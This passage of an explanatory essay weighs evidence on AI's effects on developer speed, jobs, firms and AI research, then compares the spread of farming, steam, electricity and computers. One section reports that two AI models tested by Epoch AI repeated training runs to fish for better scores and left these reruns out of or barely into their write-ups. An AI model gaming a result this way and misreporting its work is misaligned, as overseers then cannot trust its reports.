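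Screen recordings help explain the slowdown. When using AI, developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. They also knew their projects very well, and AI slowed them down more on the tasks they were most familiar with. Becker and colleagues warned that the result might not apply to new projects or unfamiliar code, where a developer has more to learn from AI.

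The study had only 16 developers, so the size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. But the researchers don't seem to have exaggerated it. The raw difference in time was 34%, and they reduced it to 19% because the tasks done with AI happened to be slightly harder.

Earlier trials had found large gains. In one, programmers with GitHub's Copilot wrote a basic web server 56% faster. In another, at Google, AI sped programmers up by 21%. Most of the researchers in the first trial worked for GitHub or its owner, Microsoft, which sell Copilot, and Google sells AI too. These commercial interests don't explain the difference from METR's result, though, because the tasks were so different. Becker and colleagues point out that a basic web server is unlike most programming work and that models' training data probably includes many examples of one.

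### What changed in the follow-up

METR's result applies to tools from the first half of 2025, which are now very old. In August 2025, the group began a second trial with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, and it published the results in February (METR, 2026). With AI, tasks took the original developers 18% less time, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. Tasks took the new developers 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero.

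Secondary accounts of this can be misleading. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, describes the estimate for the original group as "essentially unchanged", although it had changed from a 19% slowdown to an 18% speed-up.

METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than its estimates. More developers were refusing to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who did join, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

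Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take four hours by hand. AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the other six, so it saves 8 hours out of 40, or 20%. If the developer leaves three of the four tasks where AI helps out of a trial, the measured saving on the remaining seven is 2 hours out of 28, or 7%. Random assignment can't fix this, because the developer chose the tasks before they were assigned.

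Timing the work had also become harder. Some developers ran several AI agents at once or did something unrelated while an agent worked, so it was unclear how many hours to count for each task. METR called its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the speed-up and began to redesign its studies.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot of a new design in which everyone does the same task. Participants had eight hours to speed up a model-training program, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Nobody had to work without AI, which avoids the problem of participants refusing to do so. But this also means the pilot compares two models on a single task and doesn't show how much AI helps compared with no AI.

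Surveys are easier to run than trials, and they produce larger estimates. Respondents to a survey that METR (2026) published in May estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew how badly developers had misjudged AI's effect in the first trial. The respondents could be right about 2026, but people also said AI helped in early 2025, when METR's trial found the opposite.

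Finishing a task sooner can also create work for someone else. *Vibe Coding* cites data on 22,000 developers from Faros AI, which sells software for monitoring engineering teams. By May 2026, individual developers were still producing more with AI, but code review time, bugs per developer and incidents per set of changes had grown several times faster than output. This doesn't mean that the extra work and errors outweighed the gains. If review takes one hour of a 40-hour week and triples, it adds two hours, while a 20% gain in output is worth eight. Faros also had no control group, and teams that adopt AI quickly may be changing in other ways.

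### Jobs and pay

Payroll records can show changes in employment without relying on people's opinions of what AI has done. For *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, published in August 2025, the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used records from the payroll company ADP covering millions of American workers. They compared employment from late 2022 to mid-2025 in jobs that AI can do much of, such as programming and customer service, with employment in jobs it can do little of. Employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs fell by 13% relative to the least exposed ones. Employment of older workers in the most exposed jobs held steady or grew.

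A relative fall of 13% doesn't mean that 13% of the jobs disappeared. If employment of young people grows by 5% in the least exposed jobs and falls by 9% in the most exposed ones, the relative fall is about 13%.

Another possible explanation is that technology companies hired too many people in 2021 and cut back when interest rates rose. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to rule this out by comparing workers at the same firm in the same month, since a shock to the whole firm should affect both groups. They also found a similar pattern when they excluded technology firms. But a firm that needs to save money may stop hiring junior programmers first, whether or not it uses AI, so their method can't fully separate the two explanations.

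In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in Denmark, in 11 occupations exposed to AI, about their use of chatbots and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Chatbot users reported saving about 3% of their time on average, but their pay and recorded hours had not changed compared with those of similar workers. The confidence intervals ruled out average effects larger than 1%.

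These results don't necessarily conflict. The Danish study mostly shows that chatbots had little effect on the pay and hours of people who already had jobs. The American study found changes in employment rather than pay, mainly among people at the start of their careers. Danish and American employers may also have behaved differently. Both studies cover a period when most people used AI as a chatbot and few used agents, so neither provides much evidence about jobs at the end of 2026.

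### Firms and the national statistics

*Firm Data on AI*, published in February 2026 by Nicholas Bloom, Steven Davis and other economists, also found small effects so far. In its survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, more than 80% of firms reported no effect on either employment or productivity over the previous three years. On average, firms expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years. Executives can't observe how their firm would have done without AI, so they could easily miss a small effect.

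The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming have estimated AI's effect on the whole American economy by asking workers how much time it saves them. In late 2025, they estimated that AI was saving 1.6% of all working hours, including those of people who don't use it. Using a standard economic model, they calculated that AI could have raised productivity by up to 1.3% since ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

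That would be nearly half a percentage point a year, which is a lot for such a new technology, since American productivity usually grows by 1% to 3% a year. But the figure depends on workers' own estimates of time saved, and METR's first trial showed that workers can think they are saving time when they are losing it. Official statistics can't confirm or rule out a gain of this size, because output per hour for the whole economy varies from year to year by more than half a point for other reasons, such as recessions and changes in which industries are growing.

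### Can AI do AI research?

A large effect would matter most in AI research, because it could lead to self-improving AI. Two measurements from autumn 2026 seem to disagree about how much of that research AI can do.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI. The researchers chose a recent paper that introduced a better training method, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. They gave 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips to two AI models that had never seen the paper, and asked each to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one.

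On a generous reading, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but its method made training much slower, and adjusting for this reduced the figure to 15%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance would eventually produce a better score. Fable 5 described some of its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (a checkpoint is a saved version of a model), but it barely mentioned them in its write-up, and Sol left its own reruns out entirely. A lab that used these agents would have to pay someone to check all their work.

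Newer models that had probably been trained on the paper did better but still fell short of the original result. This suggests that coming up with a research idea and carrying it out are both difficult for them.

Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026 looks far more favourable to AI. Claude worked under human supervision, and its share had been less than 1% in February.

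Epoch AI's 15% is a measure of how much of one scientific improvement a model could achieve alone, while Anthropic's 26% is an estimate of the share of the company's work that Claude leads. The two results can be consistent because most of the work in a research lab isn't inventing new methods. Suppose a lab does 100 pieces of work in a month, of which two are attempts to invent a training method and the rest are things like preparing data, fixing code and running experiments that someone else designed. Claude could lead 26 of those other 98 and fail at both inventions.

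Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 programming sessions and found that people made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. In two case studies from AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, agents worked on the central question of an unpublished paper. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors rejected the results.

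Anthropic's staff can also choose which work to give Claude, and they have good reason to choose work it does well. Epoch AI chose a hard task that people were already known to have done. Its test had no human comparison group, and most human teams trying to invent a training method in the same time would probably fail too. So the test shows that the models couldn't match a successful piece of human research, which is a higher standard than matching an average researcher.

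Epoch's figure is easier to check than Anthropic's because it compares scores on a task that outsiders can inspect. Anthropic's figure depends on the company's own definition of "leads" and on ratings by its own models. But Epoch tested only one invention, and AI may do better or worse on others.

### Is Anthropic improving its models twice as fast?

METR has also tried to measure AI's overall effect on research at Anthropic. Its staff worked with the company's internal data from mid-August to late October 2026 and interviewed employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, by Chan and Huamani (2026) of the Associated Press.

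Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that an index of benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). For all developers' models together, the estimate was 1.4 times. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration, but was much less sure of this than of the acceleration itself. If the guess is right, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and progress without it would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before.

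Other ways of estimating the effect also give a multiplier of about two. Anthropic reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code as before 2025. From this, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated in July that AI had more than doubled researchers' effective output, assuming each line of code was worth as much as before. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree, and the assumption is doubtful for the same reasons that lines of code are a poor measure of productivity.

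Anthropic said in August that AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). METR's researchers, who could read the private version of Anthropic's report, found it less definite. It gave a central estimate just below two and said a figure above two was plausible, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a speedup of 1.97. The distinction mattered because "a factor of 2" was close to the point at which Anthropic's safety rules called for extra precautions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought Anthropic might already have crossed its early-warning threshold.

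The outside tester thought the company had, if anything, understated the acceleration, given its own evidence. People usually suspect AI companies of exaggerating what their products do.

### Who pays the testers, and who decides what they publish?

METR is funded by donations and doesn't accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though the companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free. This removes the most direct financial stake, but according to Bot Mutiny, METR acknowledged that criticising a company's redactions could affect its future access. It also disclosed that one member of the team at Anthropic had discussed a role with the company, received an offer during those talks and turned it down. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

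The companies also have a say in what METR publishes, and the terms vary:

| METR's work | What the company could do |
| --- | --- |
| Test of GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text |
| Test of Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | Anthropic could review and edit METR's draft summary |
| Assessment of Anthropic's research, November 2026 | Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public |

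In the first case, METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and METR says it changed no conclusions. But it warned readers that OpenAI could legally block conclusions based on non-public information, and told them not to treat the test as formal oversight. METR itself approved the final text about Opus 5.5 (METR, 2026).

METR had the most access in the third case, but readers can check the least of its evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers, which is plausible because details of how a lab improves its models are valuable to its rivals. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where they depended on redacted evidence. Readers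 therefore have to trust METR's judgment on the central estimate, much as they would have had to trust Anthropic's, but METR has less to gain from the answer.

In May, METR (2026) also criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for not adequately supporting its conclusion, partly because a staff survey it relied on was small and poorly framed.

Epoch AI has had a more direct financial tie to a company whose models it tests. In November 2024 it introduced FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, without saying that OpenAI had paid for it. Epoch disclosed this on 20 December, the day OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about a quarter of the problems. OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions but had agreed verbally not to train on them. Epoch held some problems back for its own checks. Epoch said its contract had prevented it from disclosing the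 funding earlier, and admitted it should have pushed harder for the right to tell the mathematicians who wrote the problems.

The public version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025. OpenAI had released a different version of the model and Epoch had changed the set of problems, so the score doesn't show that OpenAI cheated. But Epoch was willing to publish a result that embarrassed its funder, and the results of its 2026 test of AI research were unflattering to both OpenAI and Anthropic.

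Even the payroll study isn't fully independent of the AI industry. Brynjolfsson and colleagues decided which jobs were most exposed to AI using ratings that OpenAI researchers had helped develop and Anthropic's data on how people use Claude. Neither company could change the employment records, but their work influenced which workers counted as exposed.

AI companies also employ their own economists. In December 2025, *Wired* reported that at least two members of OpenAI's economic research team had left in recent months, in part because they thought the company had become reluctant to publish findings about AI's harm to the economy. One of them, Tom Cunningham, who later joined METR, had told colleagues in a parting message that the team was torn between doing rigorous research and acting as an advocate for the company.

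OpenAI disputed this picture. A spokesperson said the team does rigorous analysis that helps the public see both the benefits of AI and the disruption it may cause, and that OpenAI had widened its research since hiring its first chief economist. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, had told staff that the company should talk about hard subjects, but that it also had to build solutions because it was the one putting AI into the world. Kwon's position is defensible for a company, but it gives outsiders no way to tell whether OpenAI has held back unfavourable results. If a company runs ten sound studies and publishes only the five that make its product look good, readers will overestimate the benefits even if every published number is accurate.

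## How long did farming, steam, electricity and computers take to spread?

Farming took thousands of years to spread, steam about a century, and electricity and computers roughly forty years each. These figures are approximate because they depend on when the count starts and stops. Michael Faraday produced electric current with a magnet in 1831. Thomas Edison began selling power from a central station in 1882, and by 1919 electric motors supplied just over half of the power driving machines in American factories. Electricity took 88 years to reach that share if we count from Faraday's experiment, and 37 if we count from Edison's first sales. The productivity gains came mostly in the ten years after 1919.

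The table gives four dates for each technology. "Est." marks an estimate.

| Technology | Invention | First sale | Use by about half of potential users | Clear productivity gains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Farming | Est. 11,500 years ago | Does not apply | Unknown; over 3,000 years to cross Europe | No measurements |
| Steam | 1712 (Newcomen's engine); 1769 (Watt's patent) | 1712; 1776 for Watt's engine | Est. 1830 for British industrial power; 1869 for US factory power | After 1830 in Britain, mostly after 1850 |
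| Electricity | 1831 (Faraday); 1879 (Edison's light bulb) | 1882 | 1919 for US factory power; mid-1920s for US homes | 1919–1929 in US factories |
| Computers | Late 1940s | 1951 | Est. late 1990s for US workers; 2000 for US homes | 1995–2004 in the US |

The half-use column is based on horsepower for some entries and on homes or workers for others, so its dates are not strictly comparable. The table also doesn't show each technology spreading faster than the one before. Computers took longer than electricity to reach half use if we count from the first sale, but only about twenty years if we count from the first popular personal computers in the late 1970s.

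### Farming at a kilometre a year

Nobody can say exactly when farming began. According to *Let's go fishing*, a study of how small societies get their food, the earliest cereals with physical marks of domestication are about 12,000 to 11,000 years old, but people were cultivating wild plants before that. The study counts at least eleven regions where people domesticated plants or animals independently. Spengler, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking consensus on the domestication concept*, report that scholars still disagree about what the first steps were and how long they took.

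Pinhasi, Fort and Ammerman (2005), in *Tracing the Origin and Spread of Agriculture in Europe*, estimated how fast farming spread using radiocarbon dates for the earliest farming at 735 sites in Europe and the Near East. They measured each site's distance from places where farming might have started, then fitted a straight line to the distances and dates. For example, if farming took 2,000 years to reach a site 2,000 km further away, it spread at 1 km a year.

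The real sites are scattered around the line, so the estimated speed depends on how one fits it. Using straight-line distances, the line that best predicts distance from date gave 0.71 km a year, and the line that best predicts date from distance gave 1.04. Using longer routes that go around most of the Mediterranean raised these estimates to 0.85 and 1.22. Pinhasi and colleagues combined these results with others based on corrected radiocarbon dates to get a range of 0.6 to 1.3 km a year.

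Farming spread about 3,400 km from south-east Turkey, near its likely origin, to southern England. At 1 km a year, that would take 3,400 years, and the full range of speeds gives 2,600 to 5,700 years. Pinhasi and colleagues estimate that farming actually took more than 3,000 years, or about 100 generations, to reach north-west Europe. The pace was uneven. Farmers had reached Cyprus by about 8200 BC, but farming took almost another thousand years to reach Crete, even though people in the region already used boats.

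Archaeologists long disagreed about whether farmers moved across Europe or hunter-gatherers copied their neighbours. Pinhasi and colleagues favoured movement, because a simple model of growing, migrating families predicts about the right speed:

speed = √(am/T) ÷ (1 + aT/2)

Here *a* is the yearly rate of population growth at the frontier, *T* is the length of a generation, and *m* is the average squared distance people move in a generation. With growth of 3.2% a year, generations of 32 years and an *m* of 1,500 square kilometres (a typical move of about 39 km), the frontier advances 0.8 km a year. The full range of plausible values gives 0.6 to 1.1 km a year.

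That match is weak evidence. LaPolice, Williams and Huber (2025), in *Modeling the European Neolithic expansion suggests predominant within-group mating*, simulated the spread with different amounts of copying and found that realistic amounts hardly changed its speed. Ancient DNA is more informative, because copying would have left many farmers with hunter-gatherer ancestors. But over 75% of the ancestry of Neolithic Europe came from the early farmers of the Near East. By matching their simulations to this figure, LaPolice and colleagues estimate that fewer than one farmer in a thousand converted a hunter-gatherer in a given year.

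Pinhasi and colleagues were right that farming spread mainly because people moved. The rate of a kilometre a year therefore mostly reflects how quickly families had children and looked for new land, and it is weak evidence of how quickly people take up a useful tool when offered one.

A productivity gain from farming is also hard to define. LaPolice and colleagues assume that land could support about twenty times as many farmers as hunter-gatherers, which implies a large rise in output per hectare. Output per hour of work may not have risen, and early farmers were often in worse health than the foragers they replaced.

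### Steam

In 2004 the economic historian Nicholas Crafts estimated how much steam contributed to the growth of British output per worker. It added about 0.01 percentage points a year between 1760 and 1800 and about 0.02 between 1800 and 1830, or little more than half a percent in total over the second period. Its contribution rose to about 0.2 points a year in the 1830s and 1840s and peaked at nearly 0.4 between 1850 and 1870, about a century after James Watt patented his improved engine.

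Steam was already common in industry when it was adding so little. The historian John Kanefsky estimates that by 1830 steam engines supplied about as much power to British industry as water wheels did. But the industries that relied on steam were a small part of the economy, as Kishtainy explains in his summary of Crafts. If an industry produces 2% of national output and steam makes it 1% more productive each year, national productivity rises by only 0.02% a year.

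Early engines burned a lot of coal, so a mill on a good river had little reason to buy one. Crafts thinks steam realised its potential only when more efficient high-pressure engines spread after 1850. American factories, which had plenty of rivers, switched later. In 1869 steam supplied 52% of their power and water the other 48%, according to figures Devine compiled in *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*.

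Factories could switch from water to steam without much change inside, because an engine could turn the same shafts as a water wheel. Steam's slow start therefore seems to have been due more to the cost of the engines and the small size of the industries that used them than to any need to reorganise work. Later, though, steam did let manufacturers build factories in towns far from a river.

### From one shaft to a motor on every machine

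Electricity changed the inside of the factory much more, and *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) gives the best account of how. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned iron or steel shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts turned from morning until night even if only one machine was in use, and a breakdown could stop the whole building.

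American manufacturers began using electric motors in about 1883. At first they replaced the steam engine with a motor and kept the shafts and belts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms this way. The change made most sense for small firms. A small steam engine burned 7 to 10 pounds of coal to deliver one horsepower for an hour, while a large one could burn as little as 1.5 pounds, so owners of big factories often had good reason to keep using steam.

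In the 1890s, some manufacturers began to divide their machines into groups, each with a shorter shaft and its own motor, an arrangement called "group drive." General Electric's plant in Schenectady, New York, used 43 motors to turn about a mile of shafting. Group drive let a manager switch off one department while another worked late. It also made factories with separate wings practical, because wires are much easier to run around corners than shafts.

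The last step was "unit drive", which gave each machine its own motor and eliminated the shafts. Most engineers in the 1890s advised against this for all but the largest machines because it often needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as driving machines in groups. A group's motor only had to handle the machines likely to be working hard at the same time, while each individual motor had to handle its machine's maximum load.

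The argument was about the cost of power, but fuel was only about 0.5 to 3% of a factory's production costs. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25%, so a factory that spent $100,000 a year on production would save at most about $750 a year.

The larger benefit came from redesigning factories once the shafts were gone. Manufacturers could arrange machines in the order of the work, so that materials no longer travelled back and forth across the building. Overhead cranes could move heavy parts through the space that belts had filled, and skylights could let in daylight. Manufacturers could also build lighter, single-storey factories and extend them without stopping production. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, an engineering professor, summarised reports from manufacturers who had switched to electric drive. Their output had often risen by 20 or 30%, or more, with the same floor space, machinery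 and number of workers.

These reports probably exaggerate the typical gain, because firms that were pleased with their motors had more reason to describe them at engineering meetings. But an engineer at one motor manufacturer admitted that the industry had sold many motors by promising to cut coal bills by 20 to 60%, and that customers then found other savings nobody had promised. Those other savings were the main benefit of electricity, and the sellers had not foreseen them despite their stake in it.

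### Why old factories delayed the gains

David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, attribute the slow adoption of electricity before the 1920s mainly to old factories that still worked. Suppose a steam-powered factory makes a product for $80 in wages, fuel and materials, and its owner has already paid for the building. A new electric factory could make the product for $65, plus $25 for the building and machines, or $90 in total, so the owner saves money by waiting. A competitor with no factory would choose electricity, because a new steam-powered factory would cost $80 plus, say, $20 for the building, or $100 per product. Electricity then spreads only as fast as old factories wear out and new ones open.

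Some line shafts stayed in use for a long time. A former employee of a shoe factory in Maine told Devine that the factory used an electric motor to turn its old line shafts until 1962.

Factories also had to wait for suppliers. Toolmakers had designed their machines for belts, and in 1904 the largest makers of lathes had adapted only about 30% of their models to individual motors. Cheap power from utilities came later still. In 1909, manufacturers generated the electricity for 64% of their motor capacity themselves, but by 1919 they bought the electricity for 57% of it from utilities, which had installed large steam turbines and extended their networks. Some utilities also helped manufacturers switch to motors. From 1905, Detroit Edison lent them motors and did the engineering and installation for free.

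Between 1899 and 1909, manufacturers added about 4.1 million horsepower of electric motors and 4.0 million horsepower of steam engines that drove machines directly. An observer in 1909 could reasonably have doubted that steam was becoming obsolete.

### The surge of the 1920s

Devine's figures for American manufacturing show how long it took for electric motors to have a visible effect on productivity.

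| Year | Electric motors' share of factory power | Output per hour of work (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1889 | 0.3% | 127 | 78 |
| 1899 | 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

Between 1909 and 1919, electricity's share of factory power more than doubled, but output per hour rose by only 12%. Output per hour then rose by 72% in the next ten years. Output per unit of capital had fallen for forty years, as manufacturers bought equipment faster than they raised production, but then rose by about half.

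The horsepower shares somewhat overstate how much of the work electricity did, because unit drive needs much more motor capacity for the same job. Nobody counted how many factories used each system, so Devine uses textbooks, engineers' debates and the design of machine tools to date the spread of unit drive to the 1920s. General Electric's expert still recommended group drive for some uses in 1926.

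The surge may also have had causes other than electrification. Mass immigration from Europe ended with the First World War and the laws that followed it, and industrial wages after 1920 were 50 to 70% higher, relative to prices, than ten years earlier. Employers had more reason to save labour and became choosier about whom they hired. More young people were also finishing high school. David and Wright think the surge was so large because these changes in the labour market coincided with unit drive.

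There is good evidence that electricity mattered for productivity. Productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 groups of industries, as one would expect from a technology that nearly every factory could use. The industries that electrified more also tended to get more output from their capital. But an industry that was building many new factories would have had both new motors and new methods, so the correlation can't show how much of the gain came from the motors.

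Comparisons with other countries help a little. David and Wright measure total factor productivity, which is output relative to labour and capital combined. In American manufacturing it grew by 0.2% a year from 1909 to 1919, 5.3% in the 1920s and just under 2% from 1929 to 1937. In Japan, manufacturing growth rose from 2.2% a year to 4.3% in the 1920s, then fell back to 2.2%. British growth rose from 0.6% before the First World War to 1.9% between 1924 and 1937.

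All three countries had a surge as their factories electrified, which makes a purely American cause less likely. But British factories had gained much less than American ones by the end of the 1930s, even though they were about as electrified. David and Wright suggest that American managers had more experience with expensive labour and that American schools were producing more of the workers employers wanted. Britain also lost many of its export markets in the 1920s.

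Countries that started later could adopt a technology faster because they could learn from others' mistakes. Britain built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933. Many small Japanese weaving firms skipped steam and went from hand looms to electric ones. By 1930, Japanese industry was more fully electrified than American industry.

### Electricity in cities and on farms

Homes followed a similar path to factories. About 3% of American homes had electric light at the end of the nineteenth century and about half did by the mid-1920s, according to *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, an essay on the work of the economist Paul David. In 1940, when the census first asked about lighting, 78.7% of homes had electric light (US Census Bureau's *History and the Census*).

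The national figures don't show how far farms lagged behind other homes. According to the Census Bureau's historical statistics, about 85% of non-farm homes had electric service in 1930, but only 10% of farms did. By 1940 the figures were 91% and 33%. About half of farms had electricity by the mid-1940s, some twenty years after the country as a whole reached that level.

Farmers wanted electricity, but it cost much more to reach them. If a mile of power line costs $1,500, the cost per customer is $15 when it serves 100 city homes and $500 when it serves three farms. Private utilities mostly declined to build lines to farms. Farms began to catch up with cities after 1935, when the federal government created the Rural Electrification Administration, which made low-interest loans to cooperatives that farmers set up to build their own lines. A 1920 forecast that electricity would soon be everywhere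 would have been about right for Chicago but wrong by decades for rural Mississippi.

### Computers and Solow's remark

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." The BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* describes how spreadsheets and databases were appearing in every workplace at the time, apparently without any effect. Output per hour in American business had grown by about 1.5% a year since 1973, roughly half as fast as in the decades before.

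Paul David answered in a 1990 article, *The Dynamo and the Computer*, that an observer in 1900 could have made the same complaint about electricity. Electric motors then drove less than 5% of factory machinery, so they could hardly have shown up in national figures. Computers were at a similar stage when Solow wrote. David and Wright cite estimates that computers and other office machines provided at most 1.5% of the services American businesses got from their equipment in 1979, about 5% in 1985 and 18% in 1992.

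How firms used computers also mattered. In the early 1980s many offices had dedicated word processors, which did one job well. Personal computers replaced them because they could run any program, but many firms used the new machines as terminals for an old mainframe, or to make reports look better. As with the first motors, firms installed them but otherwise worked as before. David and Wright add that some benefits, such as booking a flight by telephone at any hour, never appeared in the output statistics.

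Output per hour in American business eventually grew faster, rising by nearly 3% a year between 1995 and 2004, about twice the earlier rate. Growth then slowed to around 1.4%. The economists Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel credited information technology with much of the acceleration. Part of it came from computer makers, as chips improved every year, and part from firms that used computers, such as large retailers that tracked their stock electronically.

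The acceleration began eight years after Solow's remark, 14 years after IBM launched its personal computer and 44 years after the first commercial computers. It lasted about as long as the surge of the 1920s. Although computing became famous for disappointing economists, Kishtainy notes that it raised productivity sooner and by more than steam did.

### Complementary investment and the productivity J-curve

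A technology also needs complementary investments, such as new buildings, skills, routines or products, before it pays off. For electric motors these included single-storey factories, redesigned lathes and power stations. For computers they were mostly training, software and new ways of organising a business. In *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023) emphasise that the cost of these investments varies from firm to firm and that each technology offers a different benefit, so two technologies that are equally hard to introduce may spread at different speeds.

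Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argue in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021) that these investments also distort the statistics. Statisticians count a firm's new warehouse as output, but if the firm spends the same amount on working out a better way to run its warehouses, they mostly count the cost and miss the result.

Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each make one unit of goods a year. It buys a new technology and assigns 10 workers to spend two years redesigning its routines.

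| Year | Goods made | New routines, valued at cost | Measured output per worker | Output per worker with routines counted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 90 | 10 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 110 | 0 | 1.10 | 1.10 |

Measured productivity falls by 10% and then rises to 10% above where it started, roughly tracing a J on a graph. The fall is misleading because the workers were still producing something of value, the firm's routines. The rise overstates the gain in efficiency. The firm invested 20 units of work in those routines, and if an ordinary investment of that size would return 4 units a year, only 6 of the 10 extra units are a true efficiency gain. The official figures count all 10 as efficiency gains because they don't include the routines as capital.

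Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that by the end of 2017, American productivity was about 16% higher than in the official figures, after allowing for hidden investment that went with computers and software. They inferred this investment from share prices. If investors value a company at far more than its buildings and equipment are worth, the difference may reflect its routines and skills, but it may also reflect monopoly power or too much optimism. During the telecom boom, this method would have counted some of investors' mistakes about internet traffic as useful investment.

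The J-curve is a good reason not to dismiss a technology just because productivity is flat or falling in its early years. But productivity can fall in the same way when firms spend years reorganising around a technology that never makes them more productive. Early productivity figures alone can't distinguish the two cases, so it would help to know whether the firms that finished reorganising first are already producing more.

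### How long technologies take to reach other countries

Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies, from steamships and railways to mobile phones and the internet, in 166 countries over about two hundred years. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), they found that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention. The lag was much shorter for newer technologies, falling from more than a century for steamships to roughly fifteen years for personal computers.

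Comin and Hobijn rarely knew when a technology was first used in a country, so they estimated the date from the shape of its later growth there. Their adoption lag ends when a technology arrives in a country, not when most people have it. By this measure, the United States had almost no lag for electric power, because Edison was selling it in New York within three years of inventing his light bulb. But American factories didn't get half their power from electric motors until 1919. The 45-year lag is therefore not an estimate of how long a technology takes to become common in the country that invented it.

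The average also includes only technologies that succeeded, since an invention that nobody adopted leaves no data. Part of the trend towards shorter lags could come from the method. If a study's data end in 2003, a technology invented in 1973 can't have an observed lag longer than 30 years, because countries that adopted it after 2003 are missing from the average. This cutoff probably isn't the main explanation, since most countries had personal computers, mobile phones and the internet by 2003.

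Newer technologies arrive sooner, but people don't use them equally everywhere. Comin and another economist, Martí Mestieri, later measured when a technology arrived separately from how much people eventually used it. They found that over two centuries, poor countries had narrowed the gap with rich ones in arrival dates but had fallen further behind in how intensively they used each technology.

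## What can those histories tell us about AI?

The histories of electricity and computers help us identify what could slow AI down, but we can't use them to predict how many years its effects will take. People who expect enormous changes and people who expect slow ones both cite these histories. So far, AI has reached people much faster than electricity did, but its measured effects on the whole economy have been small.

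### What each side takes from electricity

When Altman compared AI to electricity in front of the G20 ministers, he was relying on the late stage of electrification, when homes and factories could not do without electric power. Anthropic did the same in its prospectus. *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, also compares AI to electricity. Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI's effects to take decades, rely on an earlier stage, when factories had electric motors but had gained little from them.

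A technology can transform an industry and still take decades to do it. In 1890, one person could have said that electricity would transform manufacturing, and another that this would take until the 1920s, and both would have been right. We therefore can't infer from electricity's eventual importance that AI will have its effects quickly, or from electricity's slow start that AI will matter less than its makers say.

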